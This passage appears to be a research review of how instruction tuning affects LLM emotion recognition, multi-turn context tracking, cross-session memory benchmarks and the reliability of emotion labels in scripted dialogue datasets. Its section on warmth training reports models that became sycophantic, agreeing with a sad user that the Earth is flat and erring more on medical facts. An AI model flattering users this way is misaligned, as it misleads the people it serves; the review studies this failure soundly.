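The perplexity method also distorts scores. In the personality task the options are whole replies, and the least surprising reply is probably the blandest one, which is often wrong when the speaker is meant to be rude or eccentric. This may be why base models averaged 20.4% on that task, below the 25% expected from guessing. On offensive remarks in English they averaged 40.3%, when guessing gives 50%. Scores below chance suggest that the method favours wrong answers, so the large gain on the personality task isn't good evidence that tuning helps, either.

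For emotion, the distortion may instead favour base models. Nine of the 13 base models scored between 55.9% and 59.2% on the English emotion items, although they ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. LLaMA-65B scored 68.3% on the Chinese emotion items, compared with 59.2% in English, but only 15.2% on Chinese relationship questions and 39.1% on Chinese summaries. InternLM-7B's base version beat GPT-4 on Chinese emotion by 8 points. These models probably weren't reading emotion in Chinese better than GPT-4 was.

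A more likely explanation is that models give some emotion words a higher probability than others whatever the dialogue, and that those words happen to be the right answer more often. If one emotion were correct in more than half of the items that offer it, a model could do quite well by tending to choose that word. The accuracy tables do not break the scores down by emotion, but the test items are public, so anyone could count how often each emotion is the right answer.

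*EmpathyAgent* (2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents choose empathetic actions, had a similar problem. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 scored below the base version, which the paper attributes to the tuned model often printing empty placeholders instead of actions. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that tuning made Llama less empathetic.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the base and tuned versions the same starting point. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like outbursts in models' own replies, notes that direct comparison is difficult because base models have no training on chat-formatted prompts. It therefore had both versions of each model continue the same prewritten opening of a reply. The equivalent for emotion detection would be to test both versions in two ways, by scoring them with perplexity and by having them choose a letter.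 The four results could separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the test. Ou and colleagues report only two of them, and nobody seems to have reported the other two.

### Experiments that hold the test fixed

Several newer studies do run the same test before and after tuning, but most of them examine the model's internal computations instead of its answers. They use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the emotion in a text from the numbers the model computes while reading it. If the probe succeeds, the model contains information about the emotion, whether or not it would use that information in a reply.

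In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) applied probes to three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, two pairs from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. The 96 test texts contain no emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn, which most people would read as grief. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote four texts for each combination of eight emotions and three topics, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic of death.

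The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of an emotion above a random example of something else. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.989 | 0.987 |

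Tuning lowered the score in all three pairs, but by 0.021 at most, and the confidence intervals overlap. Probes that only had to separate emotional from neutral texts were essentially perfect for every model. Keeman concludes that emotional encoding arises when a model learns to predict text, and that tuning reorganises it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, texts about the same emotion sat closer together after tuning, whether or not they used emotion words. In Gemma, they sat farther apart.

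These results make it unlikely that tuning erases what a model picks up about emotion, at least in models of this size. Most scores are close to the maximum, though, so the test may be too easy to detect a moderate loss. Keeman also wrote all the texts alone, and no independent panel confirmed that people read the intended emotion in them.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, set a harder test with human-written texts in several languages, including Reddit comments, tweets and old German plays. They trained probes on the internal states of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, in both their base and assistant-trained forms. After assistant training, accuracy for Llama fell from 47% to 40% on English texts but rose from 40% to 45% on texts in other languages. For OLMo, it rose from 42% to 47% on English texts and stayed at 45% on the others. The changes did not all go in the same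 direction, and scores varied too much between datasets for any of them to mean much.

Assistant training may affect how models represent emotion more when they write than when they read. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning strengthened the emotion signal when some models generated text, strongly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and not at all in Mistral-7B. Tuning had little effect on how the models represented emotion in text they were only reading.

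None of this shows what a tuned model answers when asked how a speaker feels. A model can contain information without using it, which is roughly what one would expect if the test's format caused Qwen-7B's collapse.

The largest comparison of outputs covers human behaviour in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They gave the transcripts to base and tuned models and measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Tuned models predicted people worse in almost every direct comparison. The average decline from instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

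This supports a broad version of the conjecture, that training a model to be a good assistant moves it away from how people think and respond. It is weaker support for the claim about emotion, because Binz and colleagues found losses in every domain they examined, with the largest in language processing and reasoning. They also scored models on reproducing people's mistakes and quirks, which is a different skill from naming a speaker's feeling. A model could get worse at predicting how someone will misjudge a lottery without getting worse at noticing that they are upset about losing.

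Further training also does not always cause this loss. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from some of these experiments, and it predicted people's responses 0.28 standard deviations better on tasks it had not trained on.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the reverse effect, how training for emotional warmth changes task skill, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They published an extended version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with what a user believes even when it is false.

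They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 of its replies. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and was told to keep the content and factual accuracy the same. They then trained GPT-4o itself and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

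Both versions of each model then answered questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Depending on the model and the test, the original versions were wrong 4% to 35% of the time. The warm versions were wrong more often on all four tests, by 4.9 points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine, and by 7.4 points on average after adjusting for differences between models and tests. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst conditions.)

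The team also expanded some questions with a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship to the model or a false belief.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the team's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

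Four controls deal with the obvious alternative explanations:

- **General damage from retraining.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge exam and on school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the exam. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Shorter replies.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters against 877. Adjusting for length left an effect of 7.0 points.
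- **Retraining of any kind.** The team trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral (the 2025 version had this control for two models). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **The training method.** Asking three models to be warm in their instructions, without retraining, also produced extra errors, but fewer and less consistently.

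The cold-style control is the most convincing because it uses the same conversations and almost the same procedure. However, the cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth, since an instruction to be concise may also reduce hedging. GPT-4o may also have softened some facts while making the replies warmer, and the team checked only 50 of the rewritten messages.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained the style of replies and didn't test whether the warm models had become better or worse at detecting emotion. Their results therefore don't establish the mirror image of the DialogBench conjecture, in which emotional skill and task skill work against each other. The models clearly responded to sadness in the user's message, but they did so by agreeing with the user, which is a poor way to help a sad person with a medical question.

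Warmth training lowered accuracy in open-ended answers, especially where the correct answer meant contradicting somebody, but it did not lower mathematics scores. If emotional and practical skills had to share a limited capacity within a model, the mathematics scores should have fallen too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that kindness and honesty often conflict in people's own conversations and that models learn this from them. They also raise the possibility that people who rate replies during training prefer warm ones to correct ones.

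### Training that aims at emotional skill

Instruction tuning can teach emotion recognition if the instructions are about emotion. *In-Context Examples Matter* (2025) uses it to build specialised models that label the emotion of each utterance in a conversation. In *MER 2026* (2026), which covers emotion recognition with freely chosen emotion words, models with further training on emotion data did noticeably better than models tested zero-shot. A small set of high-quality human labels worked about as well there as a larger set of poorer ones. If tuning did weaken emotional perception in 2023, the likely reason is the content of the training examples, which developers can change.

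Improving the replies is harder than improving the labels. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant model that scored 60.1 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence test graded by an LLM. When they trained it to imitate human replies from a collection of empathetic conversations, its score fell to 38.2. They attribute the drop to noisy replies and a narrow range of situations. Training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini's replies instead gave 58.8, still slightly below its original score.

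They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own replies and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. Before replying, the model has to write an analysis of the user's emotion, its cause and what the user needs. An LLM judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for how well the analysis understands the user, how well the reply expresses that understanding, and how the user would probably receive it. The reward is based on the harmonic mean of these scores, which drops sharply if any score is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1 + 5), or 0.43, so a good analysis can't make up for a reply the user would probably receive badly.

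A further score covers clarity, factual accuracy and the absence of flattery, and the training subtracts half of any shortfall on it from the reward. If the reply above scored 0.6, its reward would fall by 0.2, to 0.23. This penalty targets the kind of failure that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The trained model scored 66.6 on EQ-Bench3, and people in a blind comparison preferred its replies about 70% of the time. Its score for emotional reasoning, which is closer to perception than to style, rose from 12.4 to 14.0 out of 20. However, LLMs provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what LLM judges score highly. EQ-Bench3 also doesn't test whether the model kept its knowledge and mathematical ability.

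Studies of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, suggest that the training method affects how well a model reads emotion. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning did better on stories, conversations and tasks with images or video, though by only about 2% on conversations. In one set of stories, the advantage was largest on questions about a character's attitude (11 points for a 7-billion-parameter model) and smaller on questions about an object's location.

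*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found almost no difference in theory of mind scores between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On one test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 84.5% after reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning brought the models' scores on school mathematics close to zero, and reinforcement learning did not. Ibrahim and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, but their warm models could still do the same mathematics test, probably because the models were trained on varied everyday conversations rather than a single type of puzzle.

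## How well models keep track of a long conversation

DialogBench's conversations average six to nine turns. GPT-4 came closest to human performance on questions such as slot filling, which mostly ask for something a speaker said outright. People who use an assistant for real work often have longer conversations and mention important things late, so models that do well on DialogBench may do much worse there.

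Context tracking covers at least three skills, and the user with the cover letter could need all of them. If the user asks what time the interview is, the model has to recall a stated fact. To shorten the letter, it has to combine the one-page requirement from the first message with the request in the second to leave the opening paragraph unchanged. If the user starts a new chat a week later for help with a thank-you note to the interviewers, the model has to remember information from the old chat.

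### One instruction in five messages

The main evidence on how well models combine requirements comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took instructions that existing benchmarks give all at once, split them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message.

One of the originals is a school math problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 per hour and needs five hours.

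In the split version, the user starts by asking only how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight. Four more messages add that he will be fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers as soon as it has the speed and the target will get three hours. After the message about melting, it should start again with a net rate of 12 snowballs an hour. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add the 1.2 hours Jay needs to replace them, and get 4.2 hours, which ignores the snowballs that melt during those extra 1.2 hours.

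GPT-4o proposed the pieces of each instruction, and the researchers reviewed and edited every set. The first piece always gives the goal, and the others make sense in any order. To check that nothing was lost, the researchers also gave models all the pieces in one message and discarded any instruction on which the models scored more than a fifth lower than usual.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and chose the one that best fitted the conversation, for example one that answered a question the model had just asked. The model under test was not told that more pieces were coming and could attempt an answer at any point. Its best attempt counted. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), notes that counting the best attempt favours the split setting, where a model gets several attempts instead of one.

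The experiment used six tasks, with about 100 instructions each: writing a Python function, writing a database query, writing commands that operate other software, solving a school mathematics problem, writing a caption for a table, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. The 15 models came from eight developers and ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time. With ten runs per instruction, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

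### How much the models lost

The table shows the average scores, out of 100, of two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, split | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python function | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database query | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
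| Table caption | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summary | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

All 15 models did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. On average they lost 39% of their one-message score. This is a relative loss, so a model that scored 90 would drop to about 55. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of only 28%, so the two figures presumably average different things.)

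The rewording does not explain the drop in scores, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with things the user said.

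### Lost ability and lost reliability

LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The team calculated two figures from each set of ten runs. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the model's score on a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Suppose two models both average 60 over ten instructions. Model C always solves the same six and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. Model D solves each instruction in six runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

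Splitting the instructions lowered the models' aptitude by 16% on average and raised their unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 on good runs and from 68 to 24 on bad runs.

The aptitude figure is generous, though. On the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, a model needs only two successes in ten runs to get a perfect aptitude score under the usual percentile formula. The small loss in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the problems occasionally. A user has only one run, so they will mostly notice the drop in average performance.

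Setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero for both the model and the simulated user did not solve the problem. Unreliability in split conversations was still around 30 points, compared with 3 points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o-mini when the whole instruction came at once.

In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction across just two messages lowered GPT-4o's score on bad runs from 81 to 38, and splitting it across eight lowered the score to 19. The team chose only instructions that could be split into eight pieces, so these were more complicated than most, and simpler requests would probably suffer less from a single split.

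### Forgetting is not the main problem

A natural explanation is that the model forgets what the user said earlier. Two experiments count against it.

In one test, Laban and colleagues added a last message that told the model its earlier solutions were wrong and repeated all the pieces as a list. GPT-4o's average on the four right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when given the same list at the start of a fresh chat. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the conversation before the list, including the model's own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier pieces with every new message raised the average only to 65.3.

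In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves the relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 on the split instructions without Mem0 and 56.5 with it. It scored 73.9 when another LLM first rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request. The rewriter had rules distilled from five worked examples per task, which makes the comparison with Mem0 a little uneven, but the difference is large.

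Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then rely too heavily on those answers. Liu and colleagues see early answers as a sensible response to training that rewards helpful replies and penalises evasive ones. They think the main problem is a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. For example, a model may read a user's next message as confirming its guess when the user meant to correct it. If they are right about the training, it makes assistant models worse at tracking context and possibly at reading emotion, although neither team compared base models with assistant models.

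Liu and colleagues go further and argue that better models cannot fix the problem, because the conversation does not contain what the user means. That may often be true of real users, but in this test the simulated user has provided everything by the last message, and Liu and colleagues' own rewriter recovered much of the loss from the same transcript.

The critics' better point is that the simulated user never objects to a wrong answer. A real person asking about Jay's snowballs would probably correct an answer that ignored the melting, not just mention the melting as another fact. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users also change their minds, leave things out and give up. Neither side has tested this with people.

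The experiment also has no human baseline, since only LLMs took the assistant's role. If a person were asked how long Jay needs to make his snowballs, they would most likely ask how many he wants. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than LLMs to ask follow-up questions. People's performance would therefore probably drop less, but any estimate of how much less would be a guess.

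### How this fits with the DialogBench result

GPT-4 answered 96% of DialogBench's English slot-filling questions correctly, but GPT-4.1, a stronger model, wrote a correct database query only 46% of the time when the request came in pieces. Laban and colleagues suggest an explanation. They expect the largest drops in performance on tasks where the model has to produce something new instead of finding it in the text, where there are at least three requirements, and where each new requirement changes the whole answer. A database query that must count products, compare each shop with the average, and return only the names has all three properties, while a slot-filling question about when someone leaves for Hawaii has none.

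Models therefore understand context well when they have to find facts in short conversations, where GPT-4 scored within a few points of people, but not when they have to build an answer from scattered requirements. The difference between emotion and context scores also depends on the context task used. Ou and colleagues might have reached a different main conclusion if their benchmark had used split instructions instead of slot filling.

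Nobody seems to have run the split-instruction experiment with emotions, so its results don't show whether models read emotion as well as they track context. Researchers could reveal a speaker's situation over five messages, ask for the emotion, and compare the answer with the one a model gives when it gets the same five messages in a single block. A model that settles on "irritated" after the first message might stick with it, just as it sticks with an early answer in the split-instruction experiment.

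### Following instructions over several turns

*MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, covers recall and combining requirements in the same test. It has 273 conversations of at most ten turns, each ending with a request that the model can only fulfil by using what came before. They test four abilities:

- keeping to an instruction from the first message
- using details that the user mentioned in passing
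- editing earlier versions of a text correctly
- staying consistent with the model's own earlier replies, even when the user pushes back

For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question whose answer determines whether the reply passes, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. An LLM answers these questions, and its answers matched those of experienced human raters 93% of the time.

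Scores on *MultiChallenge* have risen quickly. No model reached 50% when the benchmark launched in January 2025. In spring 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led Scale Labs' leaderboard with 75.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (71.4%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (69.2%). In March, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) had wondered in *MultiChallenge Update* whether 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods, but all three models scored higher.

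These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading 2024 models had failed. The leaderboard also lists no human score. Comparisons between the four abilities are more informative. Gupta and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% on using details from earlier messages, while the best score by any model on editing earlier versions was 57.5% and the average was about 38.5%. Models are thus much better at remembering a detail such as a nut allergy than at combining requirements, such as restoring the second draft of a letter with one change from the fourth.

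Extra reasoning has mixed effects here. GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with extended reasoning and 51.2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without it but only 37.2% at the maximum reasoning setting. That drop is so large that a technical fault may have contributed.

### Remembering across sessions

An assistant can use an old chat only if the software gives it something from that chat. According to *PersistBench* (2026), instructions that users have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that the software usually inserts a fixed set of stored notes about the user at the start of each conversation. How well an assistant remembers earlier sessions therefore depends on what the notes include as much as on the model.

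*REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real conversations. Ten Americans aged 18 to 25 each chatted with two partners on a messaging app for about three weeks, sending at least 50 messages a day. The ten resulting conversations each ran to over 16,000 words and had the typos, slang and long silences that LLM-written chats lack. Other people then wrote 728 questions about the conversations. Some require combining information from several days, some concern the order and timing of events, and some also require common sense.

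GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the key events that human annotators had listed for each session. The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge accepted.

| Question type | GPT-4o, whole chat | GPT-4o, key events | GPT-4o-mini, whole chat | GPT-4o-mini, key events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combining several days | 51.9 | 26.6 | 52.8 | 25.3 |
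| Time and order | 73.7 | 50.1 | 54.9 | 42.4 |
| Common sense | 62.1 | 34.8 | 59.9 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o missed about half of the questions that combine information from several days, even when given whole conversations short enough for it to read in full. It therefore failed to connect information it already had. The stronger model did no better than the weaker one on these questions, though it did much better on questions about time and order.

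Both models lost about half their score on the combining questions when given the list of key events. Human annotators wrote these lists, so an automatic system would probably do worse. The information missing from the lists may be the sort that matters for reading a person, such as a joke about an interview that nobody would record as an event. The study compares only models, so it is unknown how many questions people would get right after reading the chats once.

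Lee and colleagues also asked a model to write a participant's next message. Giving it more of the earlier conversation did not bring its messages closer to the real ones in tone or empathy. Training it further on the same person's other chat improved most measures of style, but the emotion matched in only 46% of messages, up from 43%. Giving a model a long record of what someone has said apparently does not teach it to write like them, a task closer to following a personality than to remembering a conversation.

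*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) similarly found, in a test with invented users, that a model did worse with notes than with the full conversation history. GPT-4o scored 0.62 out of 1 on 150 questions when it read the full history, 0.54 with Acuña's own memory system and 0.48 with Mem0. Acuña's system did slightly better than the full history on questions that connect different areas of a user's life (0.65 against 0.63), but there were only 30 of these.

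Reading the full history takes more computation as the conversation grows. LongMemEval, a widely used memory benchmark, has 500 questions about chat histories that average 104,000 tokens in the standard version and about a million in the extended one, according to *Back to Basics* (2026). *AMA* (2026) lists 126 questions about something the user or the assistant said in a single session, 133 that require combining information from several sessions, 133 about time, and 78 about facts that have since changed. An overall score therefore mixes simple recall with harder skills.

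*Locomo-Plus* (2026) criticises most such benchmarks for testing mainly whether a system can retrieve what someone said explicitly. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) adds a test of whether a model stops using outdated information. For example, the interview for the user with the cover letter has moved to Monday, so an assistant with the old date in its notes has to stop using it.

### Models of 2026

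Laban's team has repeated the split-instruction experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python functions. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to accuracy when all the pieces are given in a single message, and the original loss measured that way was about 36%.

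Liu and colleagues found no improvement in GPT-5.2. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, it averaged 91% with the full instruction (the paper says 92.7%, which doesn't match its four task scores) and 48.5% with the split one. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 63% on the same tasks. Unlike the original experiment, Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a fixed logical order, but GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in both set-ups, 50% and 54%. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.2 but still fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. *TurnWise* (2026) also reports that GPT-5 Chat gives worse replies late in a conversation than it gives to single messages.

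Training can apparently close most of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained each model, when given an instruction in pieces, to respond as a copy of itself does when given the full instruction in one message. On instructions given in pieces, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their one-message performance, and they kept nearly all of their ability on single messages. If this also works on larger models and in conversations with real users, the losses that Laban and colleagues measured reflect what developers have trained for and not a fixed limit.

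The newest models seem to have no public split-instruction scores, but some have scores on a spoken version of MultiChallenge. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) explains that this version also tests whether a model uses the sound of earlier messages and copes with speakers who correct themselves mid-sentence. The best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 60.4%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon has 58.4%, which is a tie given the margins of error. Gemini 4 Argon also solves 92% of the problems in a hard test of long software projects. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because speech makes the conversations harder, but the software test also gives the model its task at the start, unlike a conversation.

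## Emotion labels in scripted dialogue

Researchers in emotion recognition in conversation (ERC) usually ask several annotators to label the emotion in each line and treat the most common label as correct. Most published ERC scores come from four datasets labelled this way. The lines in all four come from scriptwriters, actors or people who write exercises for language learners.

### The four standard datasets

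| Dataset | Where the lines come from | Who labelled them | Labels | Neutral lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MELD | The sitcom *Friends*, with video | Three graduate students | Anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness, surprise | 47% |
| EmoryNLP | *Friends*, transcripts only | Four crowd workers per line | Joyful, mad, neutral, peaceful, powerful, sad, scared | 30% |
| DailyDialog | Conversations for English learners | Experts | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness, surprise | 83% |
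| IEMOCAP | Ten actors working in pairs | At least three people per line | Angry, excited, frustrated, happy, neutral, sad | 23% |

For *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), students watched clips of about 13,000 lines from a TV show, and each line got the label that at least two of them chose. Crowd workers had already labelled lines from the same show using only the transcripts. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, rose from 0.34 with transcripts to 0.43 with video. For the line "This guy fell asleep!", the crowd workers agreed only that it wasn't neutral, but the students saw a frustrated face, heard a raised voice and labelled it anger. Agreement may also have risen because the students were more careful than the crowd workers.

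Zahiri and Choi (2017), in *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the EmoryNLP dataset. They first had crowd workers choose from 37 emotions, but the kappa was 0.008, hardly better than chance. With seven emotions it was 0.14. Two workers chose the same label for 29% of the lines, and all four agreed on 6%. On about a quarter of the lines no label got the most votes, so Zahiri and Choi used the choice of whichever worker usually came closest to the majority. The roughly 50,000 labels cost about $680, a little over a cent each, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

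DailyDialog has 13,118 conversations of about eight lines each. Most stay on one topic, such as the weather or travel, according to *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022). Five lines in six are neutral and about one in a thousand is fearful, although the original paper, *DailyDialog* (2017), describes the collection as rich in emotion.

IEMOCAP is the oldest of the four. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded the actors performing emotional scripts and improvising scenes. According to the University of Southern California, which collected the recordings, the annotators could also choose fear or surprise, but ERC tests usually keep only the six labels in the table. Poria and colleagues give IEMOCAP's original kappa as 0.4.

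### Zero-shot scores by emotion

In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) tested four open models zero-shot on MELD, EmoryNLP and DailyDialog: a 70-billion-parameter Llama, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B. For each line, the models received all the earlier turns with the speakers' names. The table shows Llama's F1 scores next to the share of lines with each label.

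| Emotion | Share of MELD | F1 on MELD | Share of DailyDialog | F1 on DailyDialog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 0.72 | 83.2% | 0.81 |
| Joy or happiness | 16.8% | 0.60 | 12.5% | 0.54 |
| Surprise | 11.9% | 0.56 | 1.8% | 0.38 |
| Anger | 11.7% | 0.56 | 1.0% | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 7.3% | 0.47 | 1.1% | 0.25 |
| Disgust | 2.6% | 0.40 | 0.3% | 0.23 |
| Fear | 2.6% | 0.33 | 0.1% | 0.16 |

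The other three models scored 0.24 to 0.39 on disgust in MELD and 0.25 to 0.30 on fear. They often mistook disgust for anger or neutrality. On DailyDialog, no model scored above 0.16 on fear. EmoryNLP has no disgust label, but the models scored even lower there on "peaceful" and "powerful", between 0.03 and 0.11.

Some of this is because certain emotions are rare. Suppose a test has ten fearful lines among 7,740, roughly the proportion in DailyDialog. A model that finds all ten but also labels 1% of the other lines fearful produces 77 false alarms, and its F1 on fear is 0.21.

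Training on a dataset's own labels doesn't solve the problem either. Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho (2026), in *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on thousands of MELD lines. It scored 0.22 on fear and 0.27 on disgust, lower than Llama without that training. On DailyDialog, the trained model scored higher than Llama, with 0.39 on fear and 0.33 on disgust.

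The averages that Ben Khalifa and colleagues report are less reliable than their scores for single emotions. Qwen's published macro F1 on MELD is 0.369, which is the sum of its seven emotion scores divided by eight. The scoring program apparently counted answers outside the list as an eighth emotion. Qwen scored exactly 0 on joy in MELD but recognised "joyful" lines in EmoryNLP and "happiness" in DailyDialog about as well as the other models, so it probably wrote something like "happiness" where the correct label was "joy". The averages for GPT-OSS on MELD and for all four models on EmoryNLP have the same problem. Dividing by seven raises Qwen's MELD average to 0.42 and GPT-OSS's from 0.43 to 0.50.

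### Four people label the lines again

Ben Khalifa and colleagues read 300 of the models' errors and found that the answer marked wrong was often reasonable. They then drew 200 lines from each of the four datasets and asked four people to choose one emotion per line from that dataset's list. They counted the original label as a fifth opinion.

The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. Annotators agreed strongly, which seems to mean that at least four of five labels matched, on only 35% of lines, and most of those lines were neutral. On most of the others, two or three labels matched. Two matching labels are weak evidence of agreement, because five people choosing at random from seven emotions would produce at least two matching labels 85% of the time.

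The agreement figures may be too low for the datasets as a whole, because the sample had to include every emotion and so may contain a larger share of the rare, disputed ones. The kappas for MELD and EmoryNLP also match those in the original papers to two decimal places. This could be a coincidence, or the study may repeat the older figures instead of reporting new ones.

The team also looked for the causes of disagreement. EmoryNLP lines with two or three matching labels rarely contained an emotion word, and usually the speaker's intention was unclear or the line served several purposes at once. A simple classifier using such features correctly predicted the level of agreement for 84% of MELD lines and 58% of EmoryNLP lines, but it was tested on only about 25 lines per dataset.

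### One line with three labels

In one MELD scene, Joey asks, "But then who? The waitress I went out with last month?" Rachel answers, "You know? Forget it!" The three annotators chose sadness, disgust and anger.

Each of these makes sense, since Rachel could be hurt that Joey doesn't understand, appalled by his guess, or irritated at having to explain. Poria and colleagues give the line as an example of annotator disagreement and write that they removed such lines. But elsewhere the same paper shows it in the finished dataset, labeled "sadness". A model that answers "anger" is therefore marked wrong, although one of three people who watched the scene gave the same answer.

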